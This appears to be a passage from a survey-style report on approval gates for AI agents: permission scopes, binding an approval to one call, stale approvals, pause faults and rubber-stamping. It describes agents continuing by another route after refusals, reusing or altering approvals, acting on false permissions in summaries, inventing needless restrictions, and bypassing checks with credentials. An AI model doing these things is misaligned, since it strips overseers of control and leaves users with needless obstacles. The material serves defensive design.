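### The scopes that products offer

Products usually offer a choice of duration. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a session or longer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action with a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to approve one in advance.

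An exception's duration determines only when it applies. In Claude Code, users specify what it covers by writing allow-rules, which are patterns for commands that the agent may run without asking. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows every shell command that starts Python, and therefore lets the agent do almost anything.

Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026:

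- 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions altogether.

Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Anthropic, the vendor, published the figures in an article arguing for automated review in place of manual approval. They count settings, so they don't show how often a broad rule led to harm.

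An allow-rule of this kind can cancel a history-dependent rule without the user noticing. The command `python send.py` matches the pattern whether the agent has read public data or payroll records. If the system consults allow-rules first, it runs the command without checking the history. Anthropic's auto mode addresses part of this problem by ignoring allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the commands they match still go to the classifier. Those allow-rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

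The open-source agent OpenClaw uses a narrower form of "always". Kodathala and colleagues read its code and found that it ties each lasting permission to the command's exact arguments and the folder in which it runs, so approving one Python script would not cover another.

A refusal also needs a scope. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after several refusals but continued the work another way, and that it was impossible to tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users reject a whole approach, such as any action that needs a certain password, and not just one step, such as reading the password file. A monitor with labels could enforce such a refusal by blocking every call whose data derives from the password.

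### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules could spare people repeated decisions and protect them from hasty ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging an airport trip. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

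One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand into those that could run automatically and those that needed a person's approval, and it sent all seven overreach actions to the participants. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

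| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its 14.5-point difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the saving in total time was too small to distinguish from chance.

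The rules let little overreach through without a request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The study can't show why this group approved so readily. The group's approval rate also isn't fully comparable with those of the other groups, because an action under a "never" rule produced no request.

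Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know which actions would come up that day, and a ban on a whole category is a lot to commit to in advance.

Some features of the study weaken the result. The day was simulated, so nobody risked real money or data. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Among the participants assigned at random, the gap between rule-writing and per-action approval was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

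The four categories were also broad. A monitor that tracks history can offer conditions they couldn't express, such as "allow emails to the auditor unless they contain raw invoice rows". Yan suggests that the system could notice repeated approvals for the same recipient and propose a rule for that recipient, which the user should have to confirm. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference.

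### Binding an approval to one call

A one-time approval should permit exactly the call that the approver saw, and only once. ASU enforces this in five steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the proposed call in a standard form, for example with complete file paths and lower-case email addresses.
2. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. The user's phone displays the call and signs the digest together with an identifier for this request.
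4. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent submits different arguments, nothing runs.
5. The gateway marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.

For a data-flow rule, the digest has to cover more than the arguments. The call that emails report.csv contains the file's name but not its contents, so if the agent rewrites the file after the approval, an identical call will send different rows. The monitor can add a digest of the contents or keep a copy of the file as the approver saw it.

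In scripted tests, a compromised agent tried to change a call's arguments after approval or to reuse an approval. These attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never when it was bound to the call. Many tools don't bind approvals to calls. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for building agents and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, something could change the call between approval and execution. A fifth withstood changes through its normal interface but not changes to its stored data.

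Five mechanisms also failed to limit an approval to a single use, because the approval worked again after someone restored the run to an earlier saved state. The OpenAI Agents SDK was one of the five, although it correctly rejected calls whose arguments had changed. The audit covers each framework's documented mechanism, and a development team can close several of these gaps, for instance by storing approvals separately from the run. The auditors also designed ASU, so they have an interest in the comparison.

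An exact call can still have effects that the approver didn't see. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The user has approved this change, but the database contains a trigger, a piece of code that runs automatically, which also creates a notification. Their system, EffectMatch, has the application state the approved changes in advance:

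approved: {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

observed: {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification for 4711}

EffectMatch runs the update inside a database transaction, which it can still cancel, and compares the two sets. Here they differ, so it cancels both changes and stops the steps that depend on them. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct execution and rejected the faulty ones in all 39 combinations of task and fault. A transaction can't hold back an email, so for such calls Zhang and colleagues' system can only detect a mismatch afterwards and stop the steps that follow.

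EffectMatch also ties an approval to the current state of the task, so the approval lapses if, say, the vendor is added to a blocklist before the payment. It marks the approval as used before the first effect occurs, so that a restart after a crash can't pay the vendor twice. If the system crashes before the payment goes out, the approval stays used and the user may have to approve again.

### Approvals in the agent's own summaries

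An approval can leave a trace in the agent's own summaries as well as in the monitor's record. When an agent runs out of context on a long task, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The summary often mentions permissions, and the agent may get them wrong. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compares such summaries with a record of what was actually permitted in synthetic office and coding tasks.

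Some summaries extended an approval to delete one record to other records. Others still reported an approval after it had been withdrawn. One person approved a renaming at the first step and withdrew the approval at the third, but the summary reported only the approval, with a condition attached. The agent that continued from this summary carried out the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not carry out the renaming in any run.

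Errors like these were uncommon. In new runs of the test tasks, false permissions appeared in 0.1 per cent of the summaries by the small open model Qwen3-8B and in 1.3 per cent of those by gpt-oss-20b. These are lower bounds, because language models checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

When a false permission appeared, it affected what the agent did next. Replacing it with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu pooled the 120 runs only after seeing results, and neither model is close to the strongest available, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

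Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries. In one case, a rejected request to publish to the wrong place was recorded in the summary as a general need for approval, and the agent then asked for confirmation that nobody required. Part of the cause was a vague line in the instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence that explained where requirements come from reduced invented restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent of summaries on the test tasks.

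After Chu planted a false approval, adding the true permissions to the summary only partly overrode it. A monitor should therefore keep its own record of every approval and ignore the agent's account. A false sentence in a summary can then lead the agent to propose a forbidden call, but it can't make the monitor run the call. If the agent tells the approver that somebody has already agreed, the approval request can list the approvals the monitor has recorded.

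### Expiry and revocation

A one-time approval ends when the call runs, but a standing exception needs an expiry condition. A date is simple, though an event often fits better. For example, an exception for an auditor should end when the audit closes, and permission to commit without tests should end at the next edit. A limit on the number of uses helps when nobody knows how long the task will take.

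Users also change their minds before an exception expires. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems, mainly from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others turned a user's decisions during a task into lasting rules, with no way to prevent or reverse this.

Commercial agents did better overall, with exceptions. After giving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but old ones regained it when a user reopened them from the history.

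How much a revocation can undo depends on how the monitor recorded the approval. If it amended a rule, the rule is easy to change back, and later sends to the auditor will trigger approval requests again. Relabelling a file is harder to reverse because the agent may have copied the file or built others from it, and any such files will have inherited the Public label. The monitor then has to follow the provenance links forward from the original file and restore every label.

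Withdrawing an endorsement is harder still, because the model has already read the email. The monitor can again mark the model's context as untrusted, along with everything the agent has written since the endorsement. If the context also contains a summary, the safest course is to start a new context from records that don't depend on the email. These steps can't recall a message that the agent has already sent.

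## Pausing the task and acting on a late answer

A person can often judge an approval request in under a minute, as the volunteers in the CCL study did, but may not see it for hours. An agent that asks at 11 p.m. may wait until the next morning. By then, other agents may have spent the budget or a colleague may have changed the file, so the approver's answer may no longer suit the situation.

### How long agents wait

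A search of research papers found no measurements of how long deployed agents wait for approval. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, use 30 minutes as a reference value because people take tens of minutes to reply to email and reviews of code changes written by agents can take hours. The waits in their experiments are synthetic. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the reverse case, in which people wait for agents. It found that 66 per cent of production agents were allowed minutes or longer to respond, which suggests that many tasks can tolerate a short pause.

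An organisation can measure its approval delays by logging when the agent asks, when the approver opens the request, when they answer and when the call runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting approval latency as evidence that human approval works. For agents that hand over to a person only when triggered, it also recommends recording the time to acknowledgement and the actions taken during the delay. A single latency figure can't distinguish an approver who studied a request for ten minutes from one who opened it after ten minutes and approved it at once.

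Five research agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours on a first draft without asking for permission. Suppose a similar agent starts a six-hour task at 22:00 and needs approval after one, two, four and five hours of work. The table gives the time of each request and its answer.

| | Answered within 20 minutes | Nobody available until 08:00 | Nobody until 08:00, but the agent continues |
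|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 23:00, 23:20 | 23:00, 08:00 | 23:00, 08:00 |
| Second request | 00:20, 00:40 | 09:00, 09:20 | 00:00, 08:00 |
| Third request | 02:40, 03:00 | 11:20, 11:40 | 02:00, 08:00 |
| Fourth request | 04:00, 04:20 | 12:40, 13:00 | 03:00, 08:00 |
| Task finished | 05:20 | 14:00 | Shortly after 08:00 |

In all three cases, the approver spends perhaps three minutes deciding. Nearly all the delay in the middle column comes from the first request, which stops the agent for nine hours. Asking for foreseeable approvals before the user goes to bed would help, but a faster interface wouldn't. The last column assumes that no later step needs the result of a paused call, which is often false.

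### The steps of a pause

The system first saves the pending call. *SemaClaw* (2026), a program for personal agents, stores the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call, so that the session can continue after any delay. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a production work-order system that also stores the records the agent had identified and its risk assessment. When the approver agrees, the system resumes with those values instead of working them out again.

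For a history-dependent rule, the monitor must also save its own state, including labels, running totals and the events that led to its verdict. If the monitor for the invoice task restarted overnight without this state, it would begin again in CLEAN and allow the agent to send the raw rows.

While a task is paused, the server can discard its KV cache, the intermediate results the language model has computed for the text so far. Choi and Joshi found that keeping the caches of 72 paused requests in the memory of the server's graphics processors reduced its output for active requests by 41 per cent. When a cache was discarded, the server had to recompute it on resumption, which raised the delay before the model's first output from about 70 to 700 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice after a half-hour wait.

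The system then notifies the approver. Each request needs its own identifier, because several can be open at once. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a program with a single slot for the "current request" can apply an answer to a request the person never saw. The program should also reject a second answer to the same request.

When approval arrives, the monitor rechecks the call, runs it and returns the result to the agent. It shouldn't rely on the agent to propose the call again. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents left 68 of 3,300 approved actions unfinished. One agent had approval for two actions, carried out the first and asked again about the second. Another lost track of an approved exchange while doing other work. The agents followed refusals more reliably in these tests, carrying out none of 300 refused actions.

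A message telling the agent to resume can also take effect twice. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, after the agent's conversation was summarised, the agent treated a resumption message it had already answered as new and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. That did little harm, but the same mistake with an approval could lead the agent to repeat a payment if the monitor didn't mark each approval as used.

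### Blocking the agent or letting it continue

Stopping the whole agent is the simplest way to wait. Its trajectory then stays as the approver saw it, but other agents and people can still change shared files and budgets.

In Pan and Hou's system, the agent instead receives an identifier for the pending approval and can do other work, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative. The system notifies the agent when the answer arrives. One risky call therefore doesn't hold up the whole session, but each step the agent takes while waiting adds to the history on which the request was based.

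Suppose the invoice agent has asked to send report.csv to the auditor's shared mailbox and continues working:

| Next step | Effect on the pending request |
|---|---|
| Read a supplier's price list | None, because the file and the call already exist |
| Add bank details to report.csv | The attachment no longer matches the request |
| Give a second person access to the mailbox | More people would receive the rows |
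| Send the auditor the totals | The auditor may no longer need the rows |

The first step can go ahead. The next two steps should either wait or cause the monitor to withdraw the request and issue a new one. The last step breaks no rule, but the approver would want to know about it.

To decide this automatically, the monitor needs a list of everything the request depends on. Peng and Wu attach such a list to each action in MasuGate, their system for agents that share budgets and stock. They call each named piece of state, such as one team's budget, a "scope". For an action i, the list must satisfy

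scopesᵢ ⊇ Rᵢᴾ ∪ Rᵢᴱ ∪ Wᵢᴱ,

where Rᵢᴾ is the state that the rule reads, Rᵢᴱ the state that the action itself reads, and Wᵢᴱ the state that it changes. A missing scope could let a conflicting action through, while an unnecessary one only makes some actions wait.

An agent can therefore continue with any step that doesn't change the scopes of its pending request. This works well when a rule depends on one file or budget, but helps much less when it depends on the highest sensitivity of any data read in the session, because almost any read could change that.

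The agent also has to allow for the pending call never happening. If it spends the night writing three documents on the assumption that the auditor has the rows, a refusal in the morning wastes that work. The approver may also feel pressure to agree when so much work depends on the answer.

### When nobody answers

Joshi compares three policies. Denying the request after a timeout lets the agent move on, but the program makes the decision instead of the person. Waiting without a limit leaves the decision with the person, but can stall the task indefinitely. Waiting with one reminder also leaves the decision with the person, and makes a forgotten request less likely. Four of the five agent programs that Joshi tested on this point wait without a limit.

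Joshi's own program never answers an approval request automatically while it is running. But in scheduled jobs and other unattended work, it immediately refuses any call that would need approval and tells the agent that nobody is there. This agrees with IMDA's advice to deny by default when supervisors are unreachable, but it requires someone to write rules in advance for everything the job may do.

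Joshi assumes somebody is watching if a person sent the message that started the work. The six-hour task would pass this test because the user started it, even though they then went to bed. An overnight agent therefore needs another signal, such as the user's working hours or an "away" setting.

The system should record an unanswered request as expired, not refused. Joshi describes a program that answered "cancel" to an open request as it shut down, and the agent took this as a refusal. An agent that makes this mistake may abandon a legitimate plan. The system should tell the agent that nobody answered and that the action did not run. If the approver later clicks "Approve" on the expired request, the monitor should check the facts again and show a new request if the action is still useful.

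The time limit on an approval request should depend on what the wait prevents. If the blocked agent isn't holding anything others need, the request can wait for days. A request that reserves part of a shared budget should expire sooner, and a payment due at noon needs an answer, or another approver, well before noon.

### How an approval becomes stale

An approval is stale when the facts that justified it change before the action runs. Peng and Wu illustrate this with a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit. Suppose a separate rule requires a manager to approve agent A's transfer:

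```
10:00   9 of 10 spent    A asks to transfer 1 credit and waits
10:20   9 of 10 spent    B transfers 1 credit without needing approval
10:40  10 of 10 spent    the manager approves A's transfer
```

A's transfer was within the budget when A requested it, and B's was within the budget when it ran, but running A's transfer at 10:40 would bring the total to 11. The manager made no mistake, because the request was accurate at 10:00. An ordinary check for conflicting database changes might not detect the problem, since the transfers take money from different accounts and conflict only because both count toward the team's total.

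Peng and Wu consider a result correct only if it matches the result of running the actions one at a time in some order, with each checked immediately before it takes effect. Neither order of A and B allows both transfers, so the system has to stop one of them.

### Rechecking, holding and reserving

A monitor can meet this standard in three ways. It can recheck the budget when the manager answers and deny A's transfer if the credit is gone. It can hold the team's budget, so B has to wait for the manager's decision on A. Or it can reserve 1 credit for A, so the budget rule counts 10 credits as taken and denies B immediately.

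Peng and Wu compared these methods with a lock that stops all teams' transfers until the approver answers. They simulated 64 clients making transfers for up to 64 teams. One transfer in ten needed approval, which took one second. The last three columns show the share of unrelated transfers that finished within that second.

| Method | Approvals that became invalid | 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
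|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck on the answer | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Hold the team's budget | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the amount | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking prevented overspending, but wasted every approval. The experiment was designed to produce such conflicts, so the 100 per cent waste rate doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work. A team with plenty of budget left would lose few approvals. The figures for 64 teams are low partly because of overhead from the prototype and its database.

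The difference between holding and reserving was clearer in a smaller test with one pending transfer, 16 unrelated transfers and one that competed for the same budget. Both methods let all 16 unrelated transfers finish during the wait. The system denied the competing transfer after about a second with a hold and immediately with a reservation.

That difference matters far more when the approver takes nine hours, because a hold would stop all of the team's other transfers overnight. If the team had spent 6 of its 10 credits and an agent wanted approval for 2 more, a reservation would leave 2 credits for everyone else. The monitor must return the reserved credits if the approver refuses or the request expires. Until then, it may deny a useful payment because the credits are reserved for one that the approver will later reject.

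Reservations work for quantities such as money, stock and computing quotas, but not for conditions such as "the tests have passed since the last edit". For that rule, the monitor can either lock the files until the answer arrives or recheck the condition when it does. Locking is reasonable for a few minutes, but would be impractical overnight in a repository that several people use.

Peng and Wu also ran 256 scripted purchasing tasks with some budgets close to their limits. In their setup, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit decided on budget and stock before the purchase took effect, and it lost an average of 2.6 of 14.2 approvals to changes in between. Omnigent, another tool, lost an average of 19.2 of 20.8. MasuGate lost none, whether it rechecked or reserved. Peng and Wu designed the workload and configured the competing tools, and no language model or human approver took part.

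MasuGate can protect a budget only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate. An administrator who edits the database directly could make an approval stale. Many outside services can't take part in a database transaction, so the monitor has to reserve the money first and then find out whether the payment succeeded. Peng and Wu leave that procedure to future work.

### What the recheck should compare

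When the approver has knowingly permitted a violation, the monitor has to compare the current violation with the one the approver accepted. Suppose the limit is 10 credits, the team has spent 9, and the approver permits a payment of 2, for a total of 11. If another approved payment of 2 goes out first, this one would bring the total to 13. Both totals violate the rule, so checking it again wouldn't show that the excess has grown from 1 credit to 3.

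*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing every fact, rule version and authority that a decision used. If any of them changes, the approval lapses and the system decides again. Unrelated events don't affect the approval. Restoring an old value doesn't revive a lapsed approval, because the record still contains the change.

In their insurance example, an agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before payment. Checking the $5,000 limit again would catch this. Catching the problem in their second example requires the stored facts. A senior underwriter approves a property policy after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The approval is still on file and the underwriter still has authority to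 give it, but never considered the fourth exception.

Bhadane and colleagues argue that this recheck has to happen at dispatch, immediately before the call goes to the system that carries it out, with no possibility of a relevant event in between. In 42 scripted cases, their method found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked anything, so the test doesn't show an advantage over other systems that check at dispatch. Two of the researchers work at runctrl.ai, which sells such controls.

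An approval can become stale even when it is bound to the call's exact arguments. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a coding agent with several sessions. While one session's approved file write waited in a queue, another session saved a newer version of the file. The system checked the user, path, operation and permission, then overwrote the newer version. In a separate test, checking the file's revision number before each write blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

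An agent that holds the necessary password or access key can skip the recheck. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) therefore give the credential only to the component that performs the check. They note that coding agents usually run with the user's own credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass that component and merge code. The component checks the approved content and the steps taken against the approval record, using the policy version fixed at the start of the transaction. For an overnight wait, Bhadane and colleagues' approach is safer because it requires a new decision if the company changes a rule during the night.

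A strict recheck can send the same request back to the approver repeatedly. One remedy is to let the approver accept a range, such as "pay this as long as the day's total stays at or below 12 credits". The approval would then stay valid when other agents make small payments.

### How quickly verdicts change

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often a verdict changes during a delay. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network, an online marketplace and a job scheduler. An automatic checker judged each proposed action, then judged it again in the state the simulator had reached eight steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3 to 48.4 per cent of cases, depending on the system.

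Those figures count changes in both directions, including actions that became acceptable during the wait, which are only missed opportunities. The share of approved actions that became unacceptable was lower, at 3.4 to 24.7 per cent. The figures can't be converted into an hourly rate for office work, because the eight steps represent different lengths of time in different simulators and no human approved anything.

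The effect of longer delays varied by system. In two systems, almost half of the verdicts had changed after one step, and the share barely rose after that. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight. A short timeout would therefore protect some systems much better than others.

Shraga and colleagues estimate how long each approval will last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change:

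estimated lifetime = distance to the limit ÷ recent change per step

The full formula also caps the lifetime and prevents division by zero. Rejecting approvals older than the estimated lifetime reduced the share that became unacceptable to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. The estimate can fail after a sudden jump, and some of the improvement may come from rejecting more actions overall.

A monitor could apply the same idea to a budget. If a payment would leave 4 credits unspent and the team has been spending 1 credit an hour, the approval should stay valid for about four hours. The system could show the approver that deadline, but it would still need to check the budget before paying.

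### Faults in the pause itself

Many developers rely on a framework to pause and resume their agents. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks with small scripted workflows that used no language model. Five of them can pause before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch, and an action running in parallel still took effect. The sixth framework, CrewAI, offers human review only after an action.

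Suppose a model proposes two calls in the same turn, a refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer that the refund is coming. The framework pauses the refund but sends the email. If the approver then refuses the refund, the customer has already received an email promising it.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval. A builder using LangGraph can therefore prevent actions from running during the pause by putting the approval in a step of its own.

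Parallel calls cause a further problem for history-dependent rules. If an agent proposes reading the customer database and emailing an outsider in the same turn, a monitor that checks both calls against the earlier history may allow both. The monitor should instead check them in sequence, provisionally adding each call to the log before checking the next.

How often this happens depends on the model and the task. In 14 per cent of runs on ten tasks written to make it possible, GPT-4o proposed another call alongside an action that needed approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 per cent. Both are older models. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear.

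Some frameworks also repeat work when they resume. In both versions of LangGraph, a step that performed an action and then asked for approval performed the action again after the answer. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents that the interrupted node, LangGraph's term for a step, restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. LangChain's JavaScript documentation describes the same restart and specifies that the workflow waits indefinitely for an answer. The manual for another framework, CloudWeGo's *Eino*, also describes rerunning the interrupted node in versions before 0.7.0. Khan found no repetition in LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework or the OpenAI Agents SDK, which keep a record of completed work.

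If the code that runs again on resume pays 2 credits, the team loses 4, and the monitor's total is also higher than the approver expected. LangGraph builders can avoid this by moving the payment into an earlier node that finishes before the pause. A developer who raised the problem in the LangChain forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* considered splitting nodes this way but found it too complicated.

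Another protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated call and return the first result instead of acting again. Pan and Hou's system stores these keys for 24 hours by default. That covers an overnight wait, but not an approval request sent on Friday evening and answered on Monday. The service should keep the key for at least as long as the approval request can stay open.

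Changing the framework may fix only one of these faults. Khan tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows that survive crashes. It didn't repeat completed actions when it resumed, but parallel actions still ran while it waited for approval. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, sits outside the framework and holds every action that affects the outside world until the approver decides. It blocked all the faults Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. It can't hold an action that bypasses it, so the builder has to make sure every tool goes through it.

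## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping in practice

Pausing a call protects people only if the approver judges the request before answering. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without judging it. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's attention as requests accumulate. Another is habit. Some approvers don't read requests even at the start of a session. Sending fewer requests helps more with fatigue than with habit.

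The most detailed figures from real use are for Claude Code. Anthropic published them in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default. The figures cover prompts about single commands, not requests raised by history-dependent rules.

### A 97 per cent approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 per cent, and neither article describes how the company counted. Users reject plans more often, turning down 39 per cent of those Claude presents for approval.

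Anthropic reads the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would approve nearly everything too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who refuses all 10 and 20 harmless ones has the same approval rate as a user who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent of prompts at random.

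| | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Random clicker | 0.3 of 10 | 29.7 of 990 | 97% |

The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether users are rubber-stamping. That takes a count of how many dangerous prompts they refused.

The comparison with plans is a little more informative, because it shows that Claude Code's users don't accept every dialog they see. But a user may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, whereas a command that carries out an accepted plan gives them little reason to object. The gap between 39 and 3 per cent therefore reflects differences in how much users find to object to, as well as differences in attention.

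### One dangerous command among many prompts

To measure missed dangers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

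The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have caught only 6 of auto mode's 116 misses if they had been asked about every command it allowed. A second reviewer helps most when they catch what the first misses, but the testers mostly caught commands that auto mode had also caught.

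Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. The decline looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. The article doesn't say whether the study randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

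Even if the decline is real, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, whereas the reviewer in Turan's simulation judges perfectly until tiredness sets in. Shorter sessions might have raised the rejection rate for dangerous commands only from 5 to 17 per cent.

The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk may look harder at a command that deletes it. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

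Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, and it chose the kind of command that both sides had to judge. "Clearly dangerous" commands suit a reviewer that reads command text, which could inflate the 89 per cent. But the testers' result is harder to excuse, because they could read the danger in the prompt. The study still shows that many people in the middle of a coding task will approve a command whose text should have stopped them.

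People can do much better in other conditions. In Yan's simulated day, participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and let 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions through. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and their answers varied with the consequences, which would not happen if they were clicking without reading. For example, 88.2 per cent allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6 per cent allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling.

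Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and answered only 18 requests, 7 of which involved overreach. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Some of the approvals Yan counted as failures may also have been deliberate, since a call to the airport could seem helpful. Participants' sense of control did not show how well the process worked, because they reported high control under all three of Yan's designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

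### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had already flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the 0-to-10 severity scale, something like overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

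Harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level tested.

Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The engineer at Gusto, for example, goes back to manual approval for production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people and auto mode were equally good at stopping it.

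The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that, out of 10,000 sessions in each mode, 6 were seriously harmful, and that the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, although the risk per session was the same. Auto mode sessions may well attract more flags for minor matters because they run longer without interruption.

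The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents more harm, but better evidence that serious harm gets past manual approval in real work as well as in a test. Some of the harmful commands, though, may have run without a prompt because a user's standing rule already allowed them.

### Independent tests of automated reviewers

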